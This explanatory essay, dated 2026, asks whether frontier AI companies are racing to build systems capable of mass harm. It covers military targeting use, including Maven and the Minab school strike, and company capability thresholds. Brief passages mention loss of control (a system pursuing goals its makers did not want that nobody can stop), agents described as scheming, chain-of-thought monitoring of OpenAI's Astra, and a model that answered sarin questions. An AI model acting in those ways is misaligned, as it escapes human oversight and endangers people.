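# Whether commercial AI developers are racing to build systems for mass harm

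## The claim and the four things it can mean

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and other data and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks at a computer. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google, Meta and xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Critics accuse these companies of racing one another to build something that could kill as many people as a nuclear weapon, or more. The companies say they compete to build useful general systems and try to contain any dangerous abilities those systems develop.

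Critics mean different things by the claim. On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the US Senate that Congress was letting companies develop, without basic safeguards, a product that experts say could wipe out humanity. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), he said the public should not have to rely on the good faith of Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, speaks of an "arms race" among technology chiefs. In Business Recorder's *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, he blames governments for letting private firms "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Common Dreams' *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button* complains instead that chief executives who begged for regulation in 2023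 were, by 2025, taking military money and competing for contracts to build autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

### Race, mass harm and dual-use

A race is competition in which each side speeds up or takes more risk because of what it sees its rivals doing or expects them to do. Two phone makers that each release a new model every autumn are only competing, but they start to race if one skips its battery tests because the other has announced an earlier launch. Political scientists usually keep "arms race" for states that build up armed forces against each other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. Russell uses the term more loosely, since his racers are companies and they are not building arms.

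Mass harm means death, injury or destruction on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction, whatever the means, but that term has no settled definition. In 1948, a UN commission listed atomic explosives, radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect (United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, *New weapons of mass destruction*, 1979). Carus (2012) identified more than 40 definitions with some official standing in *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"*, most of them variants of five. The US Department of Defense had adopted several that contradict one another.

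Numerical thresholds only partly clarify what counts as mass harm. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a survey of 272 researchers that defined a catastrophe as more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Neither Hiroshima nor Nagasaki would meet that death threshold, though a bad hurricane can exceed the damage figure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves "catastrophic" for events that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, or more than 800 million people. The 1948 wording is vaguer than either definition, but it focuses on destruction rather than cost.

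Autonomous weapons are a disputed case. A single armed drone is not a weapon of mass destruction, but Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, argued at the Modern War Institute that armed, fully autonomous swarms should count as one. He gave two reasons in a START talk, *Swarms of Mass Destruction*: a swarm can grow past any threshold, and it cannot reliably tell civilians from military targets. Size alone is not enough to justify the label, since enough rifles would also pass any threshold. The argument seems to get its force from the fact that swarms, unlike rifles, don't need people to fire them. IEEE Spectrum's *Debating Slaughterbots*, a reply to Russell and colleagues, doubts that masses of tiny lethal drones would get through a modern country's defences. It also rejects their comparison with the spread of the AK-47, because hardly anyone tries to stop AK-47s from spreading.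 The dispute also bears on policy. An article in War on the Rocks defends "weapon of mass destruction" as the one useful test of whether a new technology deserves the treatment that governments give to chemical, biological and nuclear arms.

Large cyber-attacks are harder still to place. Grey and Segerie count malware that cripples a nation's financial systems or infrastructure among catastrophic risks, and Sanders said that recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email could be the start of "catastrophic breakdowns". Malware damages computers, so people die only if something like a hospital or water system stops working, and the number of deaths depends on how long it stays down. An attack could cost far more than $100 billion without killing anyone, which would meet the survey's definition but probably not the UN commission's. A cyber-attack is best counted as mass harm only when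 it kills or destroys on that scale.

Dual-use capabilities can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Skill at finding flaws in software helps both the person who repairs them and the person who breaks in. Biology research can similarly serve both ends. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked a request for help with research into mutations that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, progressively more harmful. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that the company conceded such work can also lead to better vaccines. An outsider therefore can't infer much about why a developer built a model from the fact that it can do something dangerous.

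### Four readings

To say that AI companies are racing to build systems for mass harm can mean at least four things:

1. A company aims to create a means of mass harm (the weapons-aim reading).
2. A company builds weapons, or parts of weapons, for a state (the arms-supplier reading).
3. A company pursues general ability and foresees that dangerous skills will come with it (the by-product reading).
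4. The general system that a company pursues could itself cause a catastrophe (the loss-of-control reading).

Taken literally, the accusation is about developers' aims, and hardly anyone defends that version. The Common Dreams essay on nuclear weapons comes closest. Its author asks whether the turn to military contracts was plain greed or part of a long-term plan to speed up the military use of AI, possibly beyond human control. But the author only raises the question, and admits that the important contracts are secret and that outsiders have to rely on inference.

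It is partly a matter of record that AI companies supply armed forces. *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI, SpaceX/xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all have clearance to run models on the Department of Defense's classified networks. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on records that The Intercept sued to obtain, describes close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. It matters a great deal what the models are used for, because software that drafts supply orders is not part of a weapon in the way that software for picking targets is. Even a targeting aid may serve only ordinary strikes, which kill people but fall far short of mass harm. A critic who has shown that a company works for an army still has to show that the work leads to mass harm.

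In the by-product reading, models gain dangerous skills that nobody trained them to have, without any weapons or military work. These skills are called by-product abilities. For example, a model trained to be good at biology may become able to help someone make a pathogen. Company leaders have described this danger themselves. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on AI that could make everyone "a PhD virologist" with step-by-step guidance on building a biological weapon.

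The fear in a loss of control is that a system more capable than people will pursue goals its makers did not want, and that nobody will be able to stop it. This does not require a user who means harm. Grey and Segerie make the same distinction, using "misuse" for harm that a person deliberately does with AI and "misalignment" for harm that the system's own behaviour does despite good human intentions. Sanders and Russell are talking about misalignment, which is also the subject of the one-sentence statement signed in 2023 by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory). Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reprints the statement, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

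### Intending a harm, foreseeing it and risking it

Suppose a lorry driver takes a narrow residential street at five in the morning. If he leans on the horn to wake a man he hates, he intends the harm. If he only wants to reach the depot but knows that his engine will wake the street, he foresees the harm and puts up with it. One test is whether he has failed if everybody sleeps through the noise, which is true only in the first case. Now suppose he drives at twice the speed limit because a rival haulier is ahead of him. He doesn't want to hit anyone, and on most mornings he won't, but he is reckless because he knows that he might and has no good enough reason to take the chance.

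The weapons-aim reading accuses developers of intending harm. The arms-supplier reading accuses them of a narrower intention, since someone who builds a weapon means it to work but doesn't necessarily want any particular person dead. Sanders compared AI companies to a manufacturer of unsafe toys and a restaurant that makes its customers sick. Nobody supposes that the toy maker wanted to hurt children, so these comparisons suggest carelessness or recklessness and fit the loss-of-control reading.

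A company can foresee a by-product ability while only risking the harm it could cause. It may be nearly certain that a better model will know more about viruses, but it does not follow that anyone will use the model to release one. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study of AI and weapons of mass destruction based on a survey of weapons experts, interviews and a workshop, stresses that greater capability does not automatically lead to a weapon, because somebody must still want one and overcome the physical obstacles.

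Most of the real disagreement is over whether the risk is justified. Down To Earth's *We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans* gives three reasons why laboratories carry on despite the danger they describe: they think the benefits outweigh it, they think nobody can learn to make such systems safe without building them, and they expect someone less responsible to get there first if they stop. All three are attempts to justify the risk without denying that it exists, and the third comes close to an admission of racing.

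### Two things to prove

Anyone making the accusation has to prove both that the companies intend or foresee mass harm and that they are competing to build the systems that would cause it. The accusation would not hold for a single firm that set out to build a doomsday weapon with no rivals, or for a dozen firms that raced with no idea that anything might go wrong.

To support the weapons-aim reading, a critic would have to find a company that wants a means of mass harm and is spurred on by another company pursuing the same thing. The arms-supplier reading depends on whether companies hurry or loosen their limits because a rival would otherwise win the contract. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the department cut its use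 of Claude and that OpenAI announced its own deal hours later. This is evidence that a replacement was ready, but not that OpenAI gave up a limit to get the work. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns.

To support the by-product or loss-of-control reading, a critic has to show that companies test less or promise less *because* others are close behind. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. This is good evidence that the companies accept more risk than they once promised to, but it doesn't show why. Statements from people inside the industry suggest that competition is a cause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow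 the AI race* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, described a race between Anthropic and OpenAI to build systems that may be impossible to control. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared standards so that more cautious companies would not suffer "a competitive disadvantage".

On the same day, however, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Phillips (2026) in *Call Me A Radical*. Common Dreams reported this as "halting" development, which is a much stronger claim. The delay is evidence against racing, at least for those six weeks, because Anthropic chose it before its rivals had agreed to slow down.

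Much of the confusion in the public debate comes from using evidence for one reading of the claim to assert another. Amodei's remark about virologists is evidence of foresight, but it doesn't show that Anthropic wants such weapons to exist. Hart reports in The Verge that Amodei, Altman and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft have also pressed Congress for rules to make AI-assisted biological weapons harder to build. This suggests that they are not trying to create such weapons, though the evidence is weaker than it looks because asking for a law takes little effort. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026) uses its subtitle to group AI-guided drones in real wars with AI agents that "scheme in the digital shadows", although the drones bear on the arms trade and the agents on loss of control. Down To Earth lists the resignations of Coxon and Alex Turner together, although Coxon feared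 extinction and Turner left Google DeepMind over "killer drones".

Official reports can be misread in the same way. In 2024 a study commissioned by the US State Department warned of risks resembling those of weapons of mass destruction and named competition among frontier laboratories as a key driver. Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024) covered the study under a headline about AI "creating" new categories of such weapons, which a reader could easily take to mean that the laboratories were designing them. Probability estimates need similar care. The 272 researchers gave a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would produce a catastrophe by 2030, and the same chance for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. These figures estimate how likely the outcomes are, not whether companies intend them.

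### Who holds what

People who reject all or part of the accusation also disagree among themselves. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, told the Los Angeles Times that the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water" and help laboratories recruit. Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026) reports that President Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and said that a slowdown would only benefit China. Cameron Chell, who runs the drone maker Draganfly, told Dennis that America's adversaries are pushing ahead with military AI and that it would be irresponsible not to do the same. From the left, the World Socialist Web Site's *Behind the “A.I. Catastrophe” stampede* (2026) treats the public concern as legitimate but the campaign around it as a pretext for war-making and profit. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon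 Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI published principles in July that bar the military from using its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

| View | Who holds it | Readings asserted or denied |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies are competing to arm states | The nuclear-weapons essay in Common Dreams; in part, the World Socialist Web Site | Asserts the arms-supplier reading; the essay also hints at a weapons aim |
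| Dangerous skills come with general ability, and safeguards can contain them | OpenAI and Anthropic | Denies the weapons-aim reading; accepts the by-product reading; accepts military work within limits |
| The race to build AI that surpasses humans is itself the danger | Sanders, Russell, Coxon | Asserts the loss-of-control reading, with no need for a weapons aim |
| States are racing, so companies must keep up | Chell; Trump, as regards China | Defends military supply as necessary |
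| The catastrophe warnings are exaggerated | Guerrero-Saade, Trump | Denies the loss-of-control reading |

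## The view that AI companies are competing to arm states

Most critics of military AI complain that companies which once promised to stay out of war now help armed forces decide what to bomb, and that outsiders have almost no way to check how. They are not claiming that these companies build doomsday machines. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies machine learning in armed conflict, told Biddle that the contracts The Intercept obtained show engineers "working in lockstep" with the Department of Defense on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". She doubts the red lines that OpenAI and Anthropic advertise (uses they say they will not permit), because both had already signed contracts that covered "autonomous systems". That phrase is broad enough to include a self-driving supply truck, and the government has blacked out its descriptions of the later work, which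 might have clarified what the phrase meant.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, is one of the leading critics of military AI. She is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and objects to the department's reliance on companies to forecast the dangers of their own products. She told Biddle that the companies' forecasts offer little evidence and favour risks that serve the companies' interests, including "a purported AI arms race".

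The AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain with Airwars* (2026) introduces a joint project with Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, and mainly accuses militaries of handing life-and-death decisions to flawed technology. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty to keep such decisions under human control.

Senator Elizabeth Warren has raised similar worries in letters to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. On 23 March 2026 she wrote that the department had a duty to put meaningful limits on its use of AI. She wrote again on 6 July, after the department announced agreements with eight companies and disclosed almost nothing about the terms. Warren (2026) argues that permitting any "lawful operational use" restricts very little, because no law forbids the US military from using lethal autonomous weapons. She also notes that the department cited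 the number of users and prompts as its evidence of success, and asks how it checks the accuracy of AI-generated targets.

### Three reversals

In 2015 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. His company's model, Grok, now runs inside Maven, the US military's AI-assisted targeting programme, according to a sworn statement quoted in Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026). This only partly contradicts the letter, which concerned weapons outside human control, because officers still approve Maven's targets. His companies also entered a drone-swarm contest, which is closer to what he opposed.

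OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it deleted those words from its usage policy. The Common Dreams essay on nuclear weapons describes this as OpenAI dropping a charter commitment not to develop autonomous weapons. But Biddle places the ban in the terms of service, which govern how customers may use a product. Lifting a broad restriction on customers was a real reversal, but it isn't the same as withdrawing a promise about what the company itself would build.

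Google has changed course more clearly. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) recounts that Google was the department's first technology partner on Maven and pulled out in 2018 after protests. That year Google pledged not to pursue weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It dropped the pledge in February 2025. Khaleej Times reports that more than 600 employees have since demanded that Google keep its AI out of classified military work. But Google is among the eight suppliers that the department named in May 2026.

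### How a language model enters a targeting decision

The kill chain is the military term for the sequence from spotting something to attacking it. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* divides it into six stages (data, surveillance, identification, selection, strike and assessment) and follows a fictional man, Christo, through them. An army is watching a disused community centre when Christo's phone enters the area. Software intercepts a text message from the phone, and a language model translates it from a dialect the analyst cannot read. The translation contains the words "launching soon", which trigger an emergency procedure.

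Other software then rates from one to ten how likely Christo is to belong to the enemy. It draws on his calls, movements, contacts and social media posts, which language models have translated and sorted. His score is seven, high enough for the system to class him as an enemy fighter. The analyst has three minutes to check the evidence and confirms the score without getting through all of it. The system produces an intelligence report, and command quickly signs off and sends a surveillance drone.

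Language models do only part of this work. Image-recognition software picks out the trucks at the site, and older statistical methods produce the score. "AI chose the target" can therefore refer to several kinds of software, and frontier developers may have supplied only one of them.

The Maven Smart System, built by the data-analysis company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications in a single display, as Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Palantir's system has included Anthropic's Claude since late 2024. A commander can ask it to list targets of one kind, such as radar stations or senior officers, and rank them by strategic importance. Maven then proposes which unit should attack and with what munitions. After the strike, it goes through the damage reports and produces a new list, all within minutes.

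According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Claude also drafts a legal justification for each strike. Human officers are supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike. The system has more than 100,000 users, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

Engineers call this kind of software decision support, because it informs a choice that a person still makes. Critics think the label understates the software's influence. Daitzman argues in *When a Guess Becomes a Target* that a system which summarises and ranks evidence shapes what the person approving a strike can know. An officer may follow every rule and still act on a bad summary. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it, makes this more likely. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the think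 tank Chatham House, who fears that approval could become "a mere formality".

This argument is more convincing when it concerns whether an officer can catch a mistake. An officer with an hour and an independent source of information can overrule the software, but one with three minutes and only the software's own summary mostly can't, so much of the decision depends on the software's ranking. Applied without limit, the argument would make every map part of a weapon, since a wrong map can also get people killed.

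### Venezuela and Iran

The public evidence about Venezuela is limited. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, mentions reports that US forces used Claude in the capture of the country's president, Nicolás Maduro. He adds that military AI is now mostly designed to identify unknown or moving targets, as in that operation. The Jerusalem Post refers to the government's use of AI companies in Venezuela without describing what they did. Neither source establishes that Claude selected anything to attack.

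Much more is known about Iran, where the US and Israel began their war on 28 February. US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Olson (2026) quotes in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude hours earlier. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in 38 days. Accounts differ on how many of these targets came from the software. Military Times reports that it produced hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports roughly 1,000 suggested targets.

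Grok's role is less clear. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, made the sworn statement in June and also gave a figure of 2,000 targets attacked in 96 hours. Khaleej Times credits those attacks to Maven as a whole, but Common Dreams' *Pentagon Official Admits Musk AI Tool Grok Was Used* credits them to Grok. Maven seems more likely, because xAI's deal for classified systems dates from about 23 February, only days before the war. Stanley was also defending xAI against a lawsuit over the gas turbines at its data centre, which gave him a reason to present Grok as indispensable. He identified none of the targets.

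The most serious allegation concerns the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Two Tomahawk missiles hit it on the first day of the war and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays an investigation by Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former US officials. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, and the main US targeting database still listed it as military. Analysts had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to that database. Maven took in the old classification, and the school appeared among the recommended targets for the first day.

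Officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Image specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target without catching the error and remained confident that it was military, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* in The New Indian Express.

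If Bloomberg's sources are right, an AI-enabled system passed on a fatal mistake, but their account doesn't establish that Maven was "the decision-maker", as the Common Dreams essay calls it. It is not publicly known whether Claude played any part. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that Amodei says he doesn't know. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, but that finding concerns the United States' responsibility, not any particular model. In late October the Department of Defense had still not published its own inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

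### Whether better information saves lives

Defenders of military AI can also cite Minab. Albergotti's sources blame the people who gathered and checked the intelligence, and he argues that AI would probably not have made the same error. An internet search could have turned up the school, and comparing old and new satellite images would have shown the walls that separated it from the base. If software can catch what an overworked analyst misses, keeping it out of targeting could lead to more civilian deaths. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a proposed target.

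This is a good argument for using AI to check targets. In Iran, though, the military used it largely to work faster. Bloomberg's sources said the order for an overwhelming first assault had cut the time for finalising targets. Central Command had also reduced its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the school. An increase in the number of strikes can also outweigh better accuracy. If software halves the share of strikes that go wrong but lets an army carry out three times as many, the number of mistaken strikes rises by half.

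Critics also dispute the claim that military AI has made war safer for civilians. Shabibi examined Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found that harm to civilians increased, with no evidence that Maven reduced it. But Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* describes a dramatic rise in reported air strikes after a directive that Trump issued in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. More strikes could have killed more civilians with or without AI. Early Maven also relied on computer vision, which recognises objects in images, so its record is weak evidence about language models. Shabibi's finding counts against confident promises that AI protects civilians in war, but it doesn't show that AI caused the increase in harm.

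One of his cases shows how the promise can fail. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the Islamic State leader, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. On his account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was inside.

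### How far the argument reaches

The critics have a strong case that AI developers are acting as arms suppliers. At least one frontier developer's model has helped to identify targets in a war, and other developers now supply the same customer. This does not show that they are building systems for mass harm, since even the bombing of the school, a catastrophe for Minab, falls far below that scale.

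An argument about the volume of bombing could close some of that gap. Conventional bombing can kill tens of thousands of civilians, as the firebombing of Tokyo did in March 1945. The time staff need to prepare targets has helped limit how much an army can hit, and software that removes that limit makes a very large campaign easier to run. The number of civilians killed would still depend mostly on what a government chooses to bomb.

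AI could contribute to mass harm more directly through nuclear weapons. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* draws on government documents and contracting records to argue that the kind of AI used in Iran is moving into systems that predict an enemy's nuclear launch and find ways to prevent it. A false prediction could then prompt a pre-emptive strike, even if no software had the authority to fire a weapon. Such a strike would be mass harm, but this is a forecast about what armed forces may do. Holding frontier developers responsible would also require showing that their models are part of those systems.

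The evidence that companies respond to one another is mixed, partly because the Defense Department, their customer, is pushing them to compete. Warren cites a report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its limits on military use. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers. Altman called OpenAI's February agreement "definitely rushed", though he may have been hurrying to suit the department rather than to beat a rival. Anthropic kept its limits even though it lost the work as a result, so competition did not make every company give way.

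The policy reversals are also inconclusive. Google changed its rules a year after OpenAI did, which is consistent with Google following a competitor, but also with both companies wanting the same customer. The department's files probably contain better evidence. Warren asked whether the department had offered other companies terms that it refused to Anthropic, and requested every change proposed during the negotiations. Those records could show whether a supplier gave up a safeguard to win the contract.

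## The companies' own account: dangerous abilities come with general ones

The developers reply that nobody at their companies sets out to make a model dangerous. Their case for the by-product reading has four steps:

1. Customers pay for models that are good at coding, science and planning.
2. The same skills serve attack and defence.
3. A model that improves at what customers want therefore also improves at things nobody ordered.
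4. The developer has to measure those dangerous abilities and contain them.

Amodei said in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) that most of Anthropic's revenue came from selling access to its models, largely to businesses that build them into their own products. Anthropic can't know what its next customer will need, so it has good reason to make a model that can do everything. In a February 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he said that all the companies were trying to build "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", the equivalent of 10 million people with Nobel-level ability in every field. He said this would "unfortunately" matter for national defence too, for instance in controlling swarms of drones.

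The second step restates the dual-use problem, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety policy, acknowledges in biology and chemistry.

For the third step, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites how quickly models have improved across many fields at once. In four years they went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, with similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. There is better evidence from the summer of 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all announced within about three months that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons, as *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, reports. It is more likely that all four rivals wanted a model that was good at biology than that they separately decided, in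 the same few months, to add a skill none of them could sell.

But a company chooses what to include in general training. If it wanted a model that programs well but knows nothing about biological viruses, it could at least try to leave virology out. The third step is also weaker for cyberattacks, because a developer may deliberately train hacking skills to sell to defenders.

### How capability thresholds work

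A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models, found such thresholds in most of the policies it covered. The company tests a model and compares the results with the policy's description of the threshold. If they match, or if the company can't rule out a match, it has to add safeguards.

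OpenAI tracks its models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels for each. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model could open new ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development as well. OpenAI's management makes the final decision after an internal Safety Advisory Group gives its recommendations.

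On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the higher level, Critical, in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could repair them) in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. In response, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter security rules and restricted the model's access to networks and tools. It also set up monitors to read Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) and alert staff to risky actions.

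On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold and described the stronger safeguards for its release. A company may therefore still release a model that crosses even the highest threshold.

The published 2025 framework did not yet specify the responses to Critical thresholds, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, so OpenAI seems to have worked out many of the details when it already had Astra. In August the company also said it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

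GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under Anthropic's earlier policy, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. A rewrite in February 2026 moved the emphasis to disclosure, through regular Risk Reports and a published roadmap of safety goals. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May, according to Anthropic's (2026) change log. One threshold concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress compared with 2018 to 2024. Another covers new chemical and biological weapons.

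Zvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that those who can veto big advances include Anthropic's chief executive, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report. But Zvi calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

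Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" as the points at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. Version 3.1, from April, added "tracked" levels in some fields. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal governance body must approve a safety case (a documented argument that the model is safe enough) before any broad release. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new levels but calls the governance section thin and objects that the company still relies mostly on its own judgement.

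Each of the three companies writes its own thresholds, runs or commissions the tests and decides what the results mean. An outsider can tell from a threshold that a company recognised a danger, but not whether it responded well enough.

Some of the policies also take competitors' behavior into account. The AI Lab Watch post quotes a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic had a similar clause, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. These clauses permit a form of racing, though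 OpenAI's conditions limit how far it can lower its safeguards.

### Why the companies want to stay in front

The by-product argument explains how dangerous abilities arise, but not why a company that fears them should keep building the models. Anthropic calls doing so a "calculated bet" in a passage that Lawfare quotes. The company says that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

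In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one careful company might improve the rest. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

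The other argument is about authoritarian states. One of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a complete pause is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI argues that the balance of power could shift against democracy and human rights if authoritarian states obtained advanced AI while the US and its allies went without. In the same document, OpenAI declines to draw a categorical line between offence and defence, because the same capability can be either, depending on its purpose and context.

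This second argument is hard to reconcile with the by-product account. If dangerous abilities are only an unwelcome side effect, a developer should be glad to have a model without them. But a democracy that wants AI to deter its enemies may value some of those abilities. Companies that use both arguments can still truthfully say they didn't design a weapon, but it's harder for them to say they don't want any of the power these abilities give.

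### Whether a foreseen danger can be an accident

Critics can object that dangerous abilities are not accidental if the companies predicted them for years. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was meant to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks" from increasingly powerful models. In June 2025, OpenAI prepared for a model rated High in biology. It rated later models High in cybersecurity, and then built Astra, which met the company's description of the most dangerous level.

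The companies accept that they foresaw the abilities but deny that harm has to follow. Amodei says the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, what safeguards they add and whether they are willing to hold it back. He rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster.

The companies' account is a fair answer to anyone who says they want the harm, but it depends on whether their safeguards work. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that Amodei says Anthropic can build AI safely and promises to stop if that proves false, but doesn't explain why he believes it or how he would find out he was wrong. The AI Lab Watch post found large differences between companies in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their filters for biological misuse were robust, while Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing. xAI claimed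 that its models refused almost all harmful requests, but its model did not refuse direct questions about making the nerve agent sarin.

### Whether the warnings are advertising

A company that says its product is too powerful to release is also saying that it is very powerful. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this charge about two of Anthropic's models: Mythos, which the company held back from February to June 2026, and the unfinished model whose training it has delayed. In its October listing documents, Anthropic included among the risks to its business that it had put off training a new model for more than a month. It listed its shares on 19 November and announced the delay 11 days later. After the listing, Amodei presented the delay as an example for the industry.

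Only Anthropic knows when it originally planned to start training, so no outsider can check how long the delay is. Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic kept releasing the products customers were paying for, including new versions of Mythos and Fable, another of its models, ten days before the listing.

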